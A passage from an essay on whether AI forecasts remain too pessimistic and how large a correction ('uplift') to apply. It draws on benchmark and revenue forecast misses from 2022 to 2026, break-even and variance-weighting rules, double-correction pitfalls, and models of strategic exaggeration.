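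The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

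All of the update's authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The authors acknowledged that their model had been wrong and looked for its faults, but reached no firm conclusions. They also tested the effect of the new evidence alone by leaving the old model unchanged and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027, so the new evidence alone was enough to produce the whole shift. This result depends on futures to which the model had given very low probabilities, and on an estimate for which METR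 thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate was plausible.

Admitting an error is easy to confuse with correcting for it. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a news article from the same month, quotes an admission of error in its headline, but its summary points to AI speeding up research, which is new information about the world rather than a correction for the earlier error.

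All three revisions in 2026 moved the forecasts to earlier dates, but three are too few to show that the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

### How much was correction for past bias

None of the forecasters who published their reasons said they had moved their dates earlier because they had underestimated progress before. Cotra cited a possibly faster trend and then a new model. The AI Futures Project cited new measurements, and it did correct for a past record, but that was a record of expecting too much. On the published evidence, these forecasts moved almost entirely in response to new models.

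Published reasons may not reveal a private adjustment, and both forecasters made choices that could have included one. Cotra had to choose between a slower long-run trend and a faster recent one, and Kokotajlo had to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. A forecaster who remembers being too low may lean towards the faster answer each time and sincerely describe it as a judgement about the data. For Cotra, this could explain at most the four or five hours she added to the trend in January, but there is no similar limit for Kokotajlo's choices.

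The 13-year shift in the surveys cannot be divided exactly between new models and publicity, because the two arrived together and most respondents had given no earlier forecast, so they could not explain a change. The uneven changes across tasks suggest that new models were the larger cause.

This makes it hard to find a fixed amount to subtract from an old uplift. Forecasters who respond to new models may change their forecasts a lot after one release and hardly at all after the next, and the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. How much of the old bias remains depends on how far the new forecasts moved to correct it.

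## Whether AI forecasts made since then are still too low

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until it arrives, but many forecasts of test scores and company revenue have come due. Their errors show how much of the old bias remained, which varied greatly between forecasters. An uplift based on the misses of 2021 and 2022 would have made one group's forecasts for 2025 less accurate, but would have been much too small for some forecasts for 2026.

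### What the early misses measured

In Steinhardt's contest, the exact forecasts were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, and the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. In log-odds, the forecasts were too low by 1.94 and 0.45. A user would have taken the average of these two errors, 1.19, as the uplift.

The contest also covered two computer vision tests. The forecasters expected the best model to score 73.0% on recognising actions in videos, and it scored 75.3%. They were too optimistic about classifying images altered to fool the model, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%. The average error across all four tests is 0.58, about half of 1.19.

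Timing mattered even more. The MATH score came from Minerva, a language model whose developers published it on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If they had published a day later, the MATH error would have been −0.66 and the average for MATH and MMLU about −0.1. A user would then have found no sign that the forecasts were too low, even though the forecasters would have understood AI no better.

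The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, covered more subjects. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities that the experts and superforecasters gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
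|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the maths olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen no reason to treat the two groups' AI forecasts differently.

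The participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Even within AI, the direction of the error depended on the question. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a tournament on Metaculus in 2019, and in 2023 it published an analysis of the 69 questions with clear outcomes. It looked at where each outcome fell in the range the forecasters had given. The forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology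 companies, though this could have been chance. Across all the questions, the errors roughly cancelled out and no bias was visible.

Someone with only the pooled result would have left the benchmark forecasts uncorrected. Correcting the computing power forecasts by the bias measured on benchmarks would have made them worse. Some of the non-benchmark questions were weak measures of AI progress, according to the analysis itself. One was about the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

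### The first forecasts after the miss

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the best scores a year later, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had made his own forecasts in July 2022, just after seeing how low the first ones had been. He slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU, but both results were well within his range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. An uplift of 1.19 would have been much too large for either set of forecasts.

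The forecasters at Hypermind, the platform that had hosted the original contest, did worse. Their forecast for MATH was reasonable, but the MMLU score was far outside their range for the second year running. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was 72.5%, which was 0.88 too low in log-odds, about twice the previous year's error. They had another month to revise it, but their final forecast still missed badly. An uplift of 1.19 would have helped by raising the 72.5% to 90%.

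These forecasters had just seen their platform miss on both tests, with the larger miss on MATH. They might naturally have corrected most there, but they also had Minerva's score as a new starting point. The contest page may also have held their forecasts down. A participant commented that Hypermind displayed the current record next to each question, which could have anchored people who knew little about the subject. The same participant asked whether some of the forecasts had never been updated. If so, part of the remaining bias would come from people who had not reacted to the miss at all.

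At least one forecaster in the Persuasion Tournament reacted to Steinhardt's results, citing them and then writing, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Written records of such embedded adjustments are rare. The superforecasters as a group still gave low probabilities to the scores that models reached.

### Adding the old uplift to forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, later compared the 421 responses with the outcomes. Four of the questions each asked for the best percentage score by the end of the year on one benchmark: SWE-bench Verified (software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), OSWorld (simple computer tasks) or FrontierMath (very hard maths problems).

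The table shows what would have happened if a user had added 1.19 to the log-odds of each median forecast. Errors are outcome minus forecast, in log-odds.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast with old uplift | Error without uplift | Error with uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 96% | −0.55 | −1.74 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 84% | +1.03 | −0.17 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 83% | +0.57 | −0.62 |
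| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 69% | +0.03 | −1.16 |

The uplift would have raised the average absolute error from 0.54 to 0.92. It would have almost perfectly corrected the Cybench forecast, left the OSWorld forecast about as accurate as before, and made the other two much less accurate.

A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, with a score of 1 for matching human experts. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Scores can exceed 1, so the error can't be measured in log-odds, but the forecast clearly needed little correction. The result may understate what AI could do, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have done better.

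The choice of old questions largely determines how bad the uplift looks. Using the 0.58 from all four of Steinhardt's tests as the uplift would have given an average error of 0.54 for 2025, the same as with no uplift. If Minerva had come out a day later, there would have been no upward correction to add. An average of two errors as different as 1.94 and 0.45 is too unreliable to use as a correction, even for forecasts by the same people.

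There are also only four forecasts to test it on. They were too low by 0.27 on average. If the old bias was 1.19, that would make the absorbed share about 0.8. But the errors are so scattered that the 95% confidence interval for the remaining bias runs from about −0.8 to 1.35, which includes both zero and the full old bias. The comparison shows that the old uplift would have done harm on these questions, but not that it usually would.

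Even the best possible uplift would have improved these four forecasts very little. No single amount added to all of them could have brought the average error below 0.53, because the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high and the one for Cybench was far too low.

Respondents' reasons suggest why. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected companies to train their models specifically for the test, and others noted that scores often rise quickly to the maximum. An uplift for general pessimism doesn't address these beliefs about particular tests.

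Many of the respondents may never have shared the old bias, so we can't conclude that people had learned from 2022 and removed most of it. The respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, while the average forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 2047. Whether the respondents had corrected the bias or never had it, adding the uplift to their forecasts was wrong.

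They also had new evidence from OpenAI's o3, which came out just before they answered. It had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the reference scores in the survey several weeks after it opened. The higher starting point made a forecast of 40% fairly cautious, when it would have been very bold from 2%.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

Forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include prominent researchers, economists and policy specialists, give much stronger evidence of a remaining bias. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.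 Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

In September 2025, two months before the panel answered, the institute published its finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI on earlier benchmarks. So at least some of the panel had the chance to read about the bias. If they adjusted for it, they did not adjust nearly enough. Adding 1.19 to the log-odds of 14% gives 35%, very close to GPT-5.2's score.

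The score is imprecise because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the previous leading models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and had solved three between them. If GPT-5.2 had solved only three, its score would have been 20%, and the original forecast would have been closer to it than the uplifted one. The benchmark also changes its problems from time to time, and the forecasting question counts the best score on any set, so a model's score on one favourable set can determine the outcome.

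But the forecast was for the whole of 2026, and 33% was only the lowest possible outcome. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. If he is right, even 35% was much too low.

The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by then. According to Todd, the best score reached 94% in September 2026. The old uplift would have raised the experts' median forecast to 91% and the public's to 77%, both still below the score reached more than three years before 2030.

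The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, within about a year of the forecast, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

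In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

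These medians are close to a simple extension of the long-run trend. If the 80% measure doubled about every six and a half months, the long-run pace of METR's measure for 50% success, it would go from 1.5 hours to about 3.7 by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, Kokotajlo's estimate of the recent rate, it would reach 6.4 hours. The panel's medians show no sign of an upward adjustment for past bias, or of much weight on the faster trend. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October thought this was on track.

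An uplift in log-odds can't be added to a forecast of task length in hours. Task length would need a separate correction, such as a multiplier, and the misses on MATH and MMLU can't be used to estimate its size.

These early results probably exaggerate how low the panel's forecasts were overall. A forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 can prove too low as soon as a model beats it, but nobody can tell that it was too high until the date has passed. Scoring forecasts before they are due therefore finds the underestimates first. The forecasts that models have already beaten were still too low, but a user shouldn't take their average error as the bias of the whole set. The AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because Epoch AI scored every question after the end of the year.

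### A forecaster who changed his method

Todd's record shows how a bias can change within a year. After joining the panel in August 2025, he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was more than most of the panel expected, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and later reached 94%. His forecast was 3.5 below that in log-odds, about three times the old uplift of 1.19. Adding the uplift would have raised his forecast to only 61%.

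He blames two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully understood how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. Someone who treats the rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12% will greatly underestimate later progress.

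Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is his own judgement, based on less than a year of results. If he is right, his newer forecasts already contain an embedded adjustment, and a user who adds his earlier error to them will correct for it twice. With an uplift of 3.5, a new forecast of 50% would become 97%.

His forecasts didn't all err in the same direction. He expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $225bn by the end of 2026. He now thinks this may be too high, although it is within the range he gave.

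### Revenue and how companies count it

The respondents to the AI Digest's survey were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16bn, and the actual figure was $30.4bn.

Part of this error came from the survey, which gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7bn, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $6.4bn. A forecast of $16bn implies growth by a factor of 3.4 from the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4bn would have given about $22bn. Measured in ratios, the outdated starting point accounts for about half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8. If the next survey had an up-to-date starting point, a user who attributed the whole error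 to the respondents' pessimism would overcorrect the next forecast.

Whether a revenue forecast was too low also depends on how the company counts sales made through partners. Suppose an AI company's customers pay $70bn a year, and partners who resell its models keep $20bn of that. The company could report either $70bn or $50bn, so a forecast of $60bn would be too low compared with the first figure and too high compared with the second.

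Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90bn by the end of 2026, but Todd writes that the total was already $100bn in July. A different way of counting would have to lower that total by more than $10bn to put it below the forecast, and the companies still had five months to grow.

Todd's forecast of $225bn is harder to reach. If revenue kept growing as fast as in 2025, it would rise from $100bn in July to roughly $200bn by the end of the year. Other companies' revenue may make up the difference, but leaving out the partners' share would increase it. As with Croushore's forecasts of corporate profits, a user has to know which definition the forecasters had in mind before measuring their bias.

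The 2025 result is less sensitive to this problem, because a different way of counting would have to remove nearly half of the $30.4bn to reach the $16bn that respondents forecast.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts needed a correction in the other direction. The AI Futures Project reviewed the predictions *AI 2027* made up to February 2026 and estimated, from the quantitative ones alone, that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). A preliminary update in July put the pace at about 75%.

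In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Adding the old uplift would have raised the forecast from 85% to 95%. Company valuations were also lower than in the scenario, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher, at about $20bn compared with $18bn.

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. They averaged across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The result for task length also depends on which version of the forecast they use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as a curve they had published by mistake.

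By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's estimate for Anthropic that one of the most important quantities, how much AI speeds up AI research, was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up software research, had been behind the scenario.

Suppose a user had corrected the scenario in February by stretching all its dates to match a 65% pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that the acceleration METR estimates for November 2026 would come in about April 2027, 24 months after publication. At a 65% pace, that would take 37 months, until May 2028. If METR's estimate is right, the original date was five months too late and the corrected date was 18 months too late. The estimate is very uncertain, but the correction would have moved this date the wrong way unless the true acceleration was much smaller.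 Correcting the benchmark predictions by the same method would have been reasonable.

### Groups, quantities and years

No single uplift could have corrected all these forecasts. The expert panel underestimated the pace of progress, but Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader should have expected whatever they promised in six months to take between six and eighteen months.

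Groups that err in the same direction can still need very different corrections. For FrontierMath in 2030, the gap between the experts' 75% and the public's 50% is 1.10 in log-odds, almost as large as the old uplift. A correction that was right for one group would have left the other wrong by that much. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A correction that suits the group's median may therefore be quite wrong for a particular member, especially one of the quarter or so who already expected 90% or more.

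The error depends as much on the quantity being forecast as on the group forecasting it. In the AI Digest's survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%. The error is −1.18 in log-odds, the same size as the old uplift but in the opposite direction. Adding the uplift would have raised the forecast to 6%, ten times too high.

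On another set of questions in that survey, the uplift would have helped. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. With the uplift, the probabilities would have been 83%, 86% and 59%. This is weak evidence, because there were only three events and, since all of them happened, any increase in the probabilities would have looked good. Epoch AI thinks the 30% was low mainly because many respondents wrongly doubted that AI could give useful help to people with little training in biology.

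Forecasters can extend the history of benchmark scores, but they have much less data on how AI affects the public or the economy. Epoch AI suggests this is partly why respondents did worse on those questions. Businesses have had trouble predicting even their own AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the AI use that American firms expected with what they reported between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then faster for a short time, and more recently close to expectations. An uplift based on any one of these periods would have been wrong in the next.

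The same thing happened with benchmarks. Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to the survey for 2025, but she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* that her January 2026 forecast of task length seemed clearly too low by early March. AI progress had become faster than the trend she was extending, and her skill is unlikely to have declined in a few weeks.

FrontierMath shows how large such a change can be. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025, a gain of 0.78 in log-odds. A mechanical baseline that repeated this gain would have forecast 60% for the end of 2026. The score actually reached 94% by September, a gain of 3.1 in nine months. The exact gain means little because log-odds grow very quickly near 100%, but 60% is far too low on any scale. The baseline had no bias to correct and included no adjustment for past criticism, yet it missed by more than most people did in 2022.

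Old errors are therefore informative only if they come from similar forecasters predicting a similar quantity, preferably in the last year or so. That rules out using MATH and MMLU scores from 2022 to correct a revenue forecast by the expert panel in 2026. It also rules out concluding that FrontierMath forecasts are now unbiased because those in the AI Digest's survey needed almost no correction for 2025. A user who made that inference would have accepted Todd's 32% for 2026.

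## Deciding how much correction is left to apply

A user who needs a forecast today has to choose an uplift, even if it is zero. The right uplift depends on how much of the old bias remains, which the user usually knows only roughly.

### The break-even rule

Let b be the old bias, a the absorbed share and c the uplift. The forecasters' own adjustments leave a bias of (1 − a)b, and the uplift takes a further c from it. The average error afterwards is

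(1 − a)b − c

An uplift helps if the square of this is smaller than the square of (1 − a)b. When the remaining bias is positive, that requires

0 < c < 2(1 − a)b

An uplift equal to the remaining bias removes it. An uplift twice that size leaves an equally large bias in the opposite direction, and anything larger makes the bias larger than it was. Adding the whole of the old bias therefore helps only if the forecasters have already corrected for less than half of it.

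The table applies the rule to the exam panel, whose old bias was 10 points.

| Absorbed share | Bias without an uplift | Break-even uplift | Bias after adding 10 | Effect of adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | Removes the bias |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 15 | −2.5 | Cuts it by two-thirds |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | −5 | Reverses it |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 5 | −7.5 | Reverses and triples it |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | Creates a bias of 10 |

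A user who has no idea how much of the correction forecasters have already made does better, on average, by applying half the uplift than by applying all or none of it. If the absorbed share, a, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the squared bias averages 33 with either no uplift or the full 10 points, and about 8 with 5 points.

The rule applies only to the average error, and a fixed uplift doesn't reduce the scatter of individual errors around it. Suppose the panel's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Removing a bias of 10 points cuts the typical (root mean square) error from 14.1 points to 10. Removing a bias of 2.5 points cuts it only from 10.3 to 10, so a small remaining bias is hardly worth correcting.

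HM Treasury's optimism-bias guidance uses a mitigation factor much like the absorbed share, a. Project teams start with the highest standard uplift and reduce it by this factor, which is 0 if the team has managed none of the causes of past overruns and 1 if it has managed all of them. In effect, the team assumes that a is 0 until it can show otherwise. That is reasonable for a bare cost estimate. But if forecasters have read about their own misses, assuming that a is 0 is no more cautious than assuming that it is 1, because a full uplift on fully adjusted forecasts creates a bias as large as the one that remains when unadjusted forecasts get no uplift.

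### Combining a prior guess with recent errors

Most users have a rough estimate of the absorbed share, perhaps from one of the tests described earlier, and a few recent forecast errors. They can combine the two, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance, so the more certain figure counts for more.

Suppose a user has a new forecast of 60% for an AI benchmark. The old bias, from the 2022 misses on MATH and MMLU, was 1.19 in log-odds. The user thinks forecasters have absorbed about half of it, so the prior estimate of the remaining bias is 0.60. The user gives this estimate a standard deviation of 0.4, which is wide enough that any absorbed share from about −0.2 to 1.2 is plausible.

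The recent evidence is the four benchmark errors from the AI Digest's survey for 2025. They averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the standard error of the average is 0.68/√4 = 0.34.

The prior gets a weight of 1/0.4² = 6.25 and the recent average gets 1/0.34² = 8.65, so

uplift = (6.25 × 0.60 + 8.65 × 0.27) / (6.25 + 8.65) = 0.41

The log-odds of 60% also happen to be 0.41. Adding the remaining uplift gives 0.81, or about 69%. The full uplift of 1.19 would have given 83%.

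The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√14.9 = 0.26, so the user can apply the break-even rule by calculating the chance that each uplift does harm. An uplift of 0.41 does harm if the true remaining bias is below about 0.20, which has roughly a one in five chance. The full uplift does harm if the remaining bias is below 0.60, which has about a three in four chance.

*Debiasing forecasts* (2003) concluded that, in most practical settings, always correcting for bias was better than waiting until the bias was statistically significant. Some users prefer to wait, which here would mean making no correction, because the average of the four recent errors is less than one standard error from zero. The study's conditions met the significance test's assumptions, which may not hold when forecasters are reacting to publicity. That is a reason to shrink the correction towards a sensible prior,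 as the calculation above does, but not to require significance first.

Four errors are also too few to estimate their spread well. According to JCGM (2008), the international guide to uncertainty in measurement, a standard deviation calculated from four readings is uncertain by 42%. That uncertainty has little effect here, because raising or lowering the 0.68 by 42% moves the uplift to 0.47 or 0.33, and the corrected forecast stays within two percentage points of 69%.

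The choice of old bias matters more. Starting from 0.58, the average over all four tests in Steinhardt's contest, would give a prior of 0.29, an uplift of 0.28 and a forecast of 66%. The average of 1.19 comes from only two very different errors, so a standard deviation of 0.4 for the prior may be too small. Raising it to 0.5 would give the recent errors more weight and lower the uplift to 0.37.

The prior also has to come from a source other than the recent errors. Those four errors alone imply an absorbed share of about 0.8. A user who took 0.8 as the prior and then combined it with the same errors would be counting the same evidence twice. The resulting uplift would be 0.26, and the user would be too confident in it.

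### Errors that share a cause

The calculation treated the four errors as independent, but one advance can raise several benchmark scores at once. All the errors would then move in the same direction, so this shared shift would not show up in their scatter.

JCGM describes the same problem with an instrument that has a fixed offset. Taking more readings reduces the random part of the uncertainty, but not the part that comes from the offset. For the benchmark errors, the variance of the average is

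0.68²/4 + (standard deviation of the shared shock)²

If shared shocks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the variance rises from 0.12 to 0.34² + 0.4² = 0.28. The recent errors' share of the total weight falls from 58% to 37%. The uplift moves back towards the prior, to 0.48, and the forecast becomes 71%.

More benchmarks from the same year would add little. Even a hundred would have a share of only 49%, less than four independent errors would have. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show in general that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In this example, the four errors are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and no number of benchmarks from one year could be equivalent to more than about four. Errors from another year would add more if the forecasters had not changed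 their approach in between.

The user has to use other years or knowledge of the field to judge how large the shared shocks are. If a single event, such as the release of one model, explains most of the errors, they should count as little more than one error.

### Centre, range and safety margin

An uplift moves the centre of a forecast. A user may also need a range around that centre, and sometimes a deliberate margin because an error in one direction is more harmful than an error in the other. Confusing the uplift with the range or the margin is another way to correct twice.

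Companies that hold spare stock to cover forecast errors have had this problem. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) explain in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* that optimistic sales forecasts can inflate stock twice. The forecast is too high, and the planner then treats its consistent overestimates as random uncertainty and holds extra stock to cover them.

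Suppose a company forecasts sales of 1,000 units a week but sells 900 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. To meet demand in 95% of weeks, it needs about 900 + 1.645 × 50 = 982 units. A planner who measures the spread of the errors around zero, instead of around their average, gets √(100² + 50²) = 112. Adding 1.645 × 112 to the uncorrected forecast gives 1,184 units. About half of the 202 unnecessary units come from leaving the forecast uncorrected, and the rest from counting its bias as uncertainty.

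Fernández-Palacios and colleagues propose a method that estimates the bias of each product's forecasts along with the shape and spread of the errors. They tested it by simulation on 153 products from a consumer goods company. Average stock was 9.9% lower than with the company's own method, with no significant fall in the share of orders filled, although slightly more weeks had a shortage. The method changed several things at once, so the reduction in stock can't be attributed to the treatment of bias alone.

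The range for the benchmark forecast has to cover both the scatter of individual errors (0.68) and the uncertainty about the remaining bias (0.26), which combine to √(0.68² + 0.26²) = 0.73. An 80% range extends 1.28 times this amount on either side of the corrected forecast of 69%, from 47% to 85%.

### When to widen the range instead

Sometimes the user doesn't know the direction of the remaining bias. If the best guess is that forecasters have absorbed all of the old bias, but the absorbed share could easily be 0.6 or 1.4, the expected remaining bias is zero and any uplift would increase the expected squared error. The range should still widen to reflect the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.4 for the absorbed share, the 80% range around an uncorrected forecast of 60% grows from 39–78% to 34–81%.

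JCGM recommends the same treatment for a possible offset of unknown size. Analysts should describe it with a probability distribution, however rough, and include it in the total uncertainty. They should not substitute the largest error they can imagine, because nobody can properly combine such a "safe" bound with other uncertainties later.

Widening the forecast range is also better than shifting its centre when the estimated bias is small compared with the uncertainty about it. An uplift equal to the best estimate of the bias lowers the expected squared error by the square of that estimate. For an estimate of 0.41 the reduction is 0.17, which is worthwhile compared with a scatter of 0.68² = 0.46. For an estimate of 0.1 it is only 0.01, so the user may as well leave the centre unchanged.

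The choice is harder when the absorbed share is probably either 0 or 1, for instance because the user can't find out whether a panel changed its method. The halfway uplift of 0.60 has the lowest expected squared error and turns 60% into 73%. But the right central estimate is either 60% or 83%, and a decision based on 73% may suit neither. The user will find it more useful to work out what to do in each case and look for a plan that is acceptable in both.

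Ranges can be corrected twice too. Forecasters may already have widened theirs after reading that too many outcomes fell outside them. Before widening the ranges again, a user should count how many recent outcomes fell inside. If about eight in ten fell inside the 80% ranges, those ranges are already wide enough.

### Adding a margin on purpose

Suppose a laboratory is preparing safeguards for next year's models, and would lose three times as much by being unprepared for a high score as by preparing for one that doesn't occur. If losses are proportional to the size of the error, planning for the 75th percentile minimizes the expected loss, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. For the benchmark forecast, that means adding another 0.49 to the log-odds, which gives a planning figure of 79%.

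The forecast is still 69%. If the laboratory passes on only the planning figure of 79%, the next user may mistake it for an ordinary forecast and add the uplift of 0.41 again, reaching 85%. The planning figure is also designed to turn out too high about three times in four, so anyone who scored it as a forecast would conclude that the uplift was too large and cut it.

For project appraisals, HM Treasury asks for a central estimate and a range, and allows a separate P90 value, which only one in ten similar projects should exceed. To find the P90 cost of a road, an analyst ranks comparable roads by cost and takes the cost at the 90th percentile. If the ranking uses final costs, they already include any overruns, so adding an optimism-bias uplift to that P90 would be a double correction.

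The Treasury also advises against giving the contingency to the project in most cases. The government can absorb overruns on individual projects, so the contingency serves as an estimate of the reserve it may need.

### When forecasters expect the uplift

The absorbed share, treated so far as a fixed quantity for the user to estimate, can change once forecasters learn what the user plans to do.

Suppose a user correctly estimates that the exam panel's published 66% is still 4 points too low, and announces an uplift of 4 points. The panel members decide that correcting for bias is now the user's job, so they drop their own 6-point adjustment and publish 60%. This raises the remaining bias to 10 points, but the user still adds only 4 and plans for 64%, which is 6 points too low.

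Budgets often go wrong in the other direction. A department that needs £100m and expects the finance office to cut every bid by 20% will ask for £125m. If the finance office notices the padding and starts cutting by 30%, the next bid for the same work will be about £143m. As each side corrects for the other, the bids become a less reliable guide to what the work costs.

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses mathematically how experts inflate their reports. In one of its models, an expert knows the true value and wants the average reader to act on a somewhat higher one. Some readers take the report at face value, while the rest understand the expert's motives and work out the true value. In equilibrium, the expert exaggerates by the desired increase divided by the share of readers who take the report at face value.

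Suppose the true value is 60% and the expert wants readers to act on 66% on average. If half of them believe the report, the expert reports 60 + 6/0.5 = 72%. The believers act on 72%, which is more than the expert wanted. The other half subtract 12 points and act on 60%, so the average is 66%.

Now suppose only a quarter of readers still believe the report, because more of them have learned about the exaggeration. The expert reports 60 + 6/0.25 = 84%. A reader who still subtracts 12 points, which used to be the right correction, ends up at 72%. A correction can therefore go out of date because other readers have started correcting too.

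The result depends on the scale having no upper limit. An expert whose true value is 80% cannot add 24 points, because the total would exceed 100%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that in a related model, some experts with different true values all send the highest reports. Readers then can't recover the true values from those reports, whatever correction they use.

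Experts exaggerate less when they are penalized for it. Kartik and colleagues also consider a penalty that grows with the square of the exaggeration, and find that doubling it halves the most an expert will exaggerate. Publishing forecasters' accuracy scores may act as such a penalty. The models apply better to people who gain from a high number, such as bidders for a budget or companies forecasting their own revenue, than to a panel that only wants to be accurate.

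### Advisers who exaggerated after a warning

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a test of what happens when advisers know their audience has been told to be wary. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

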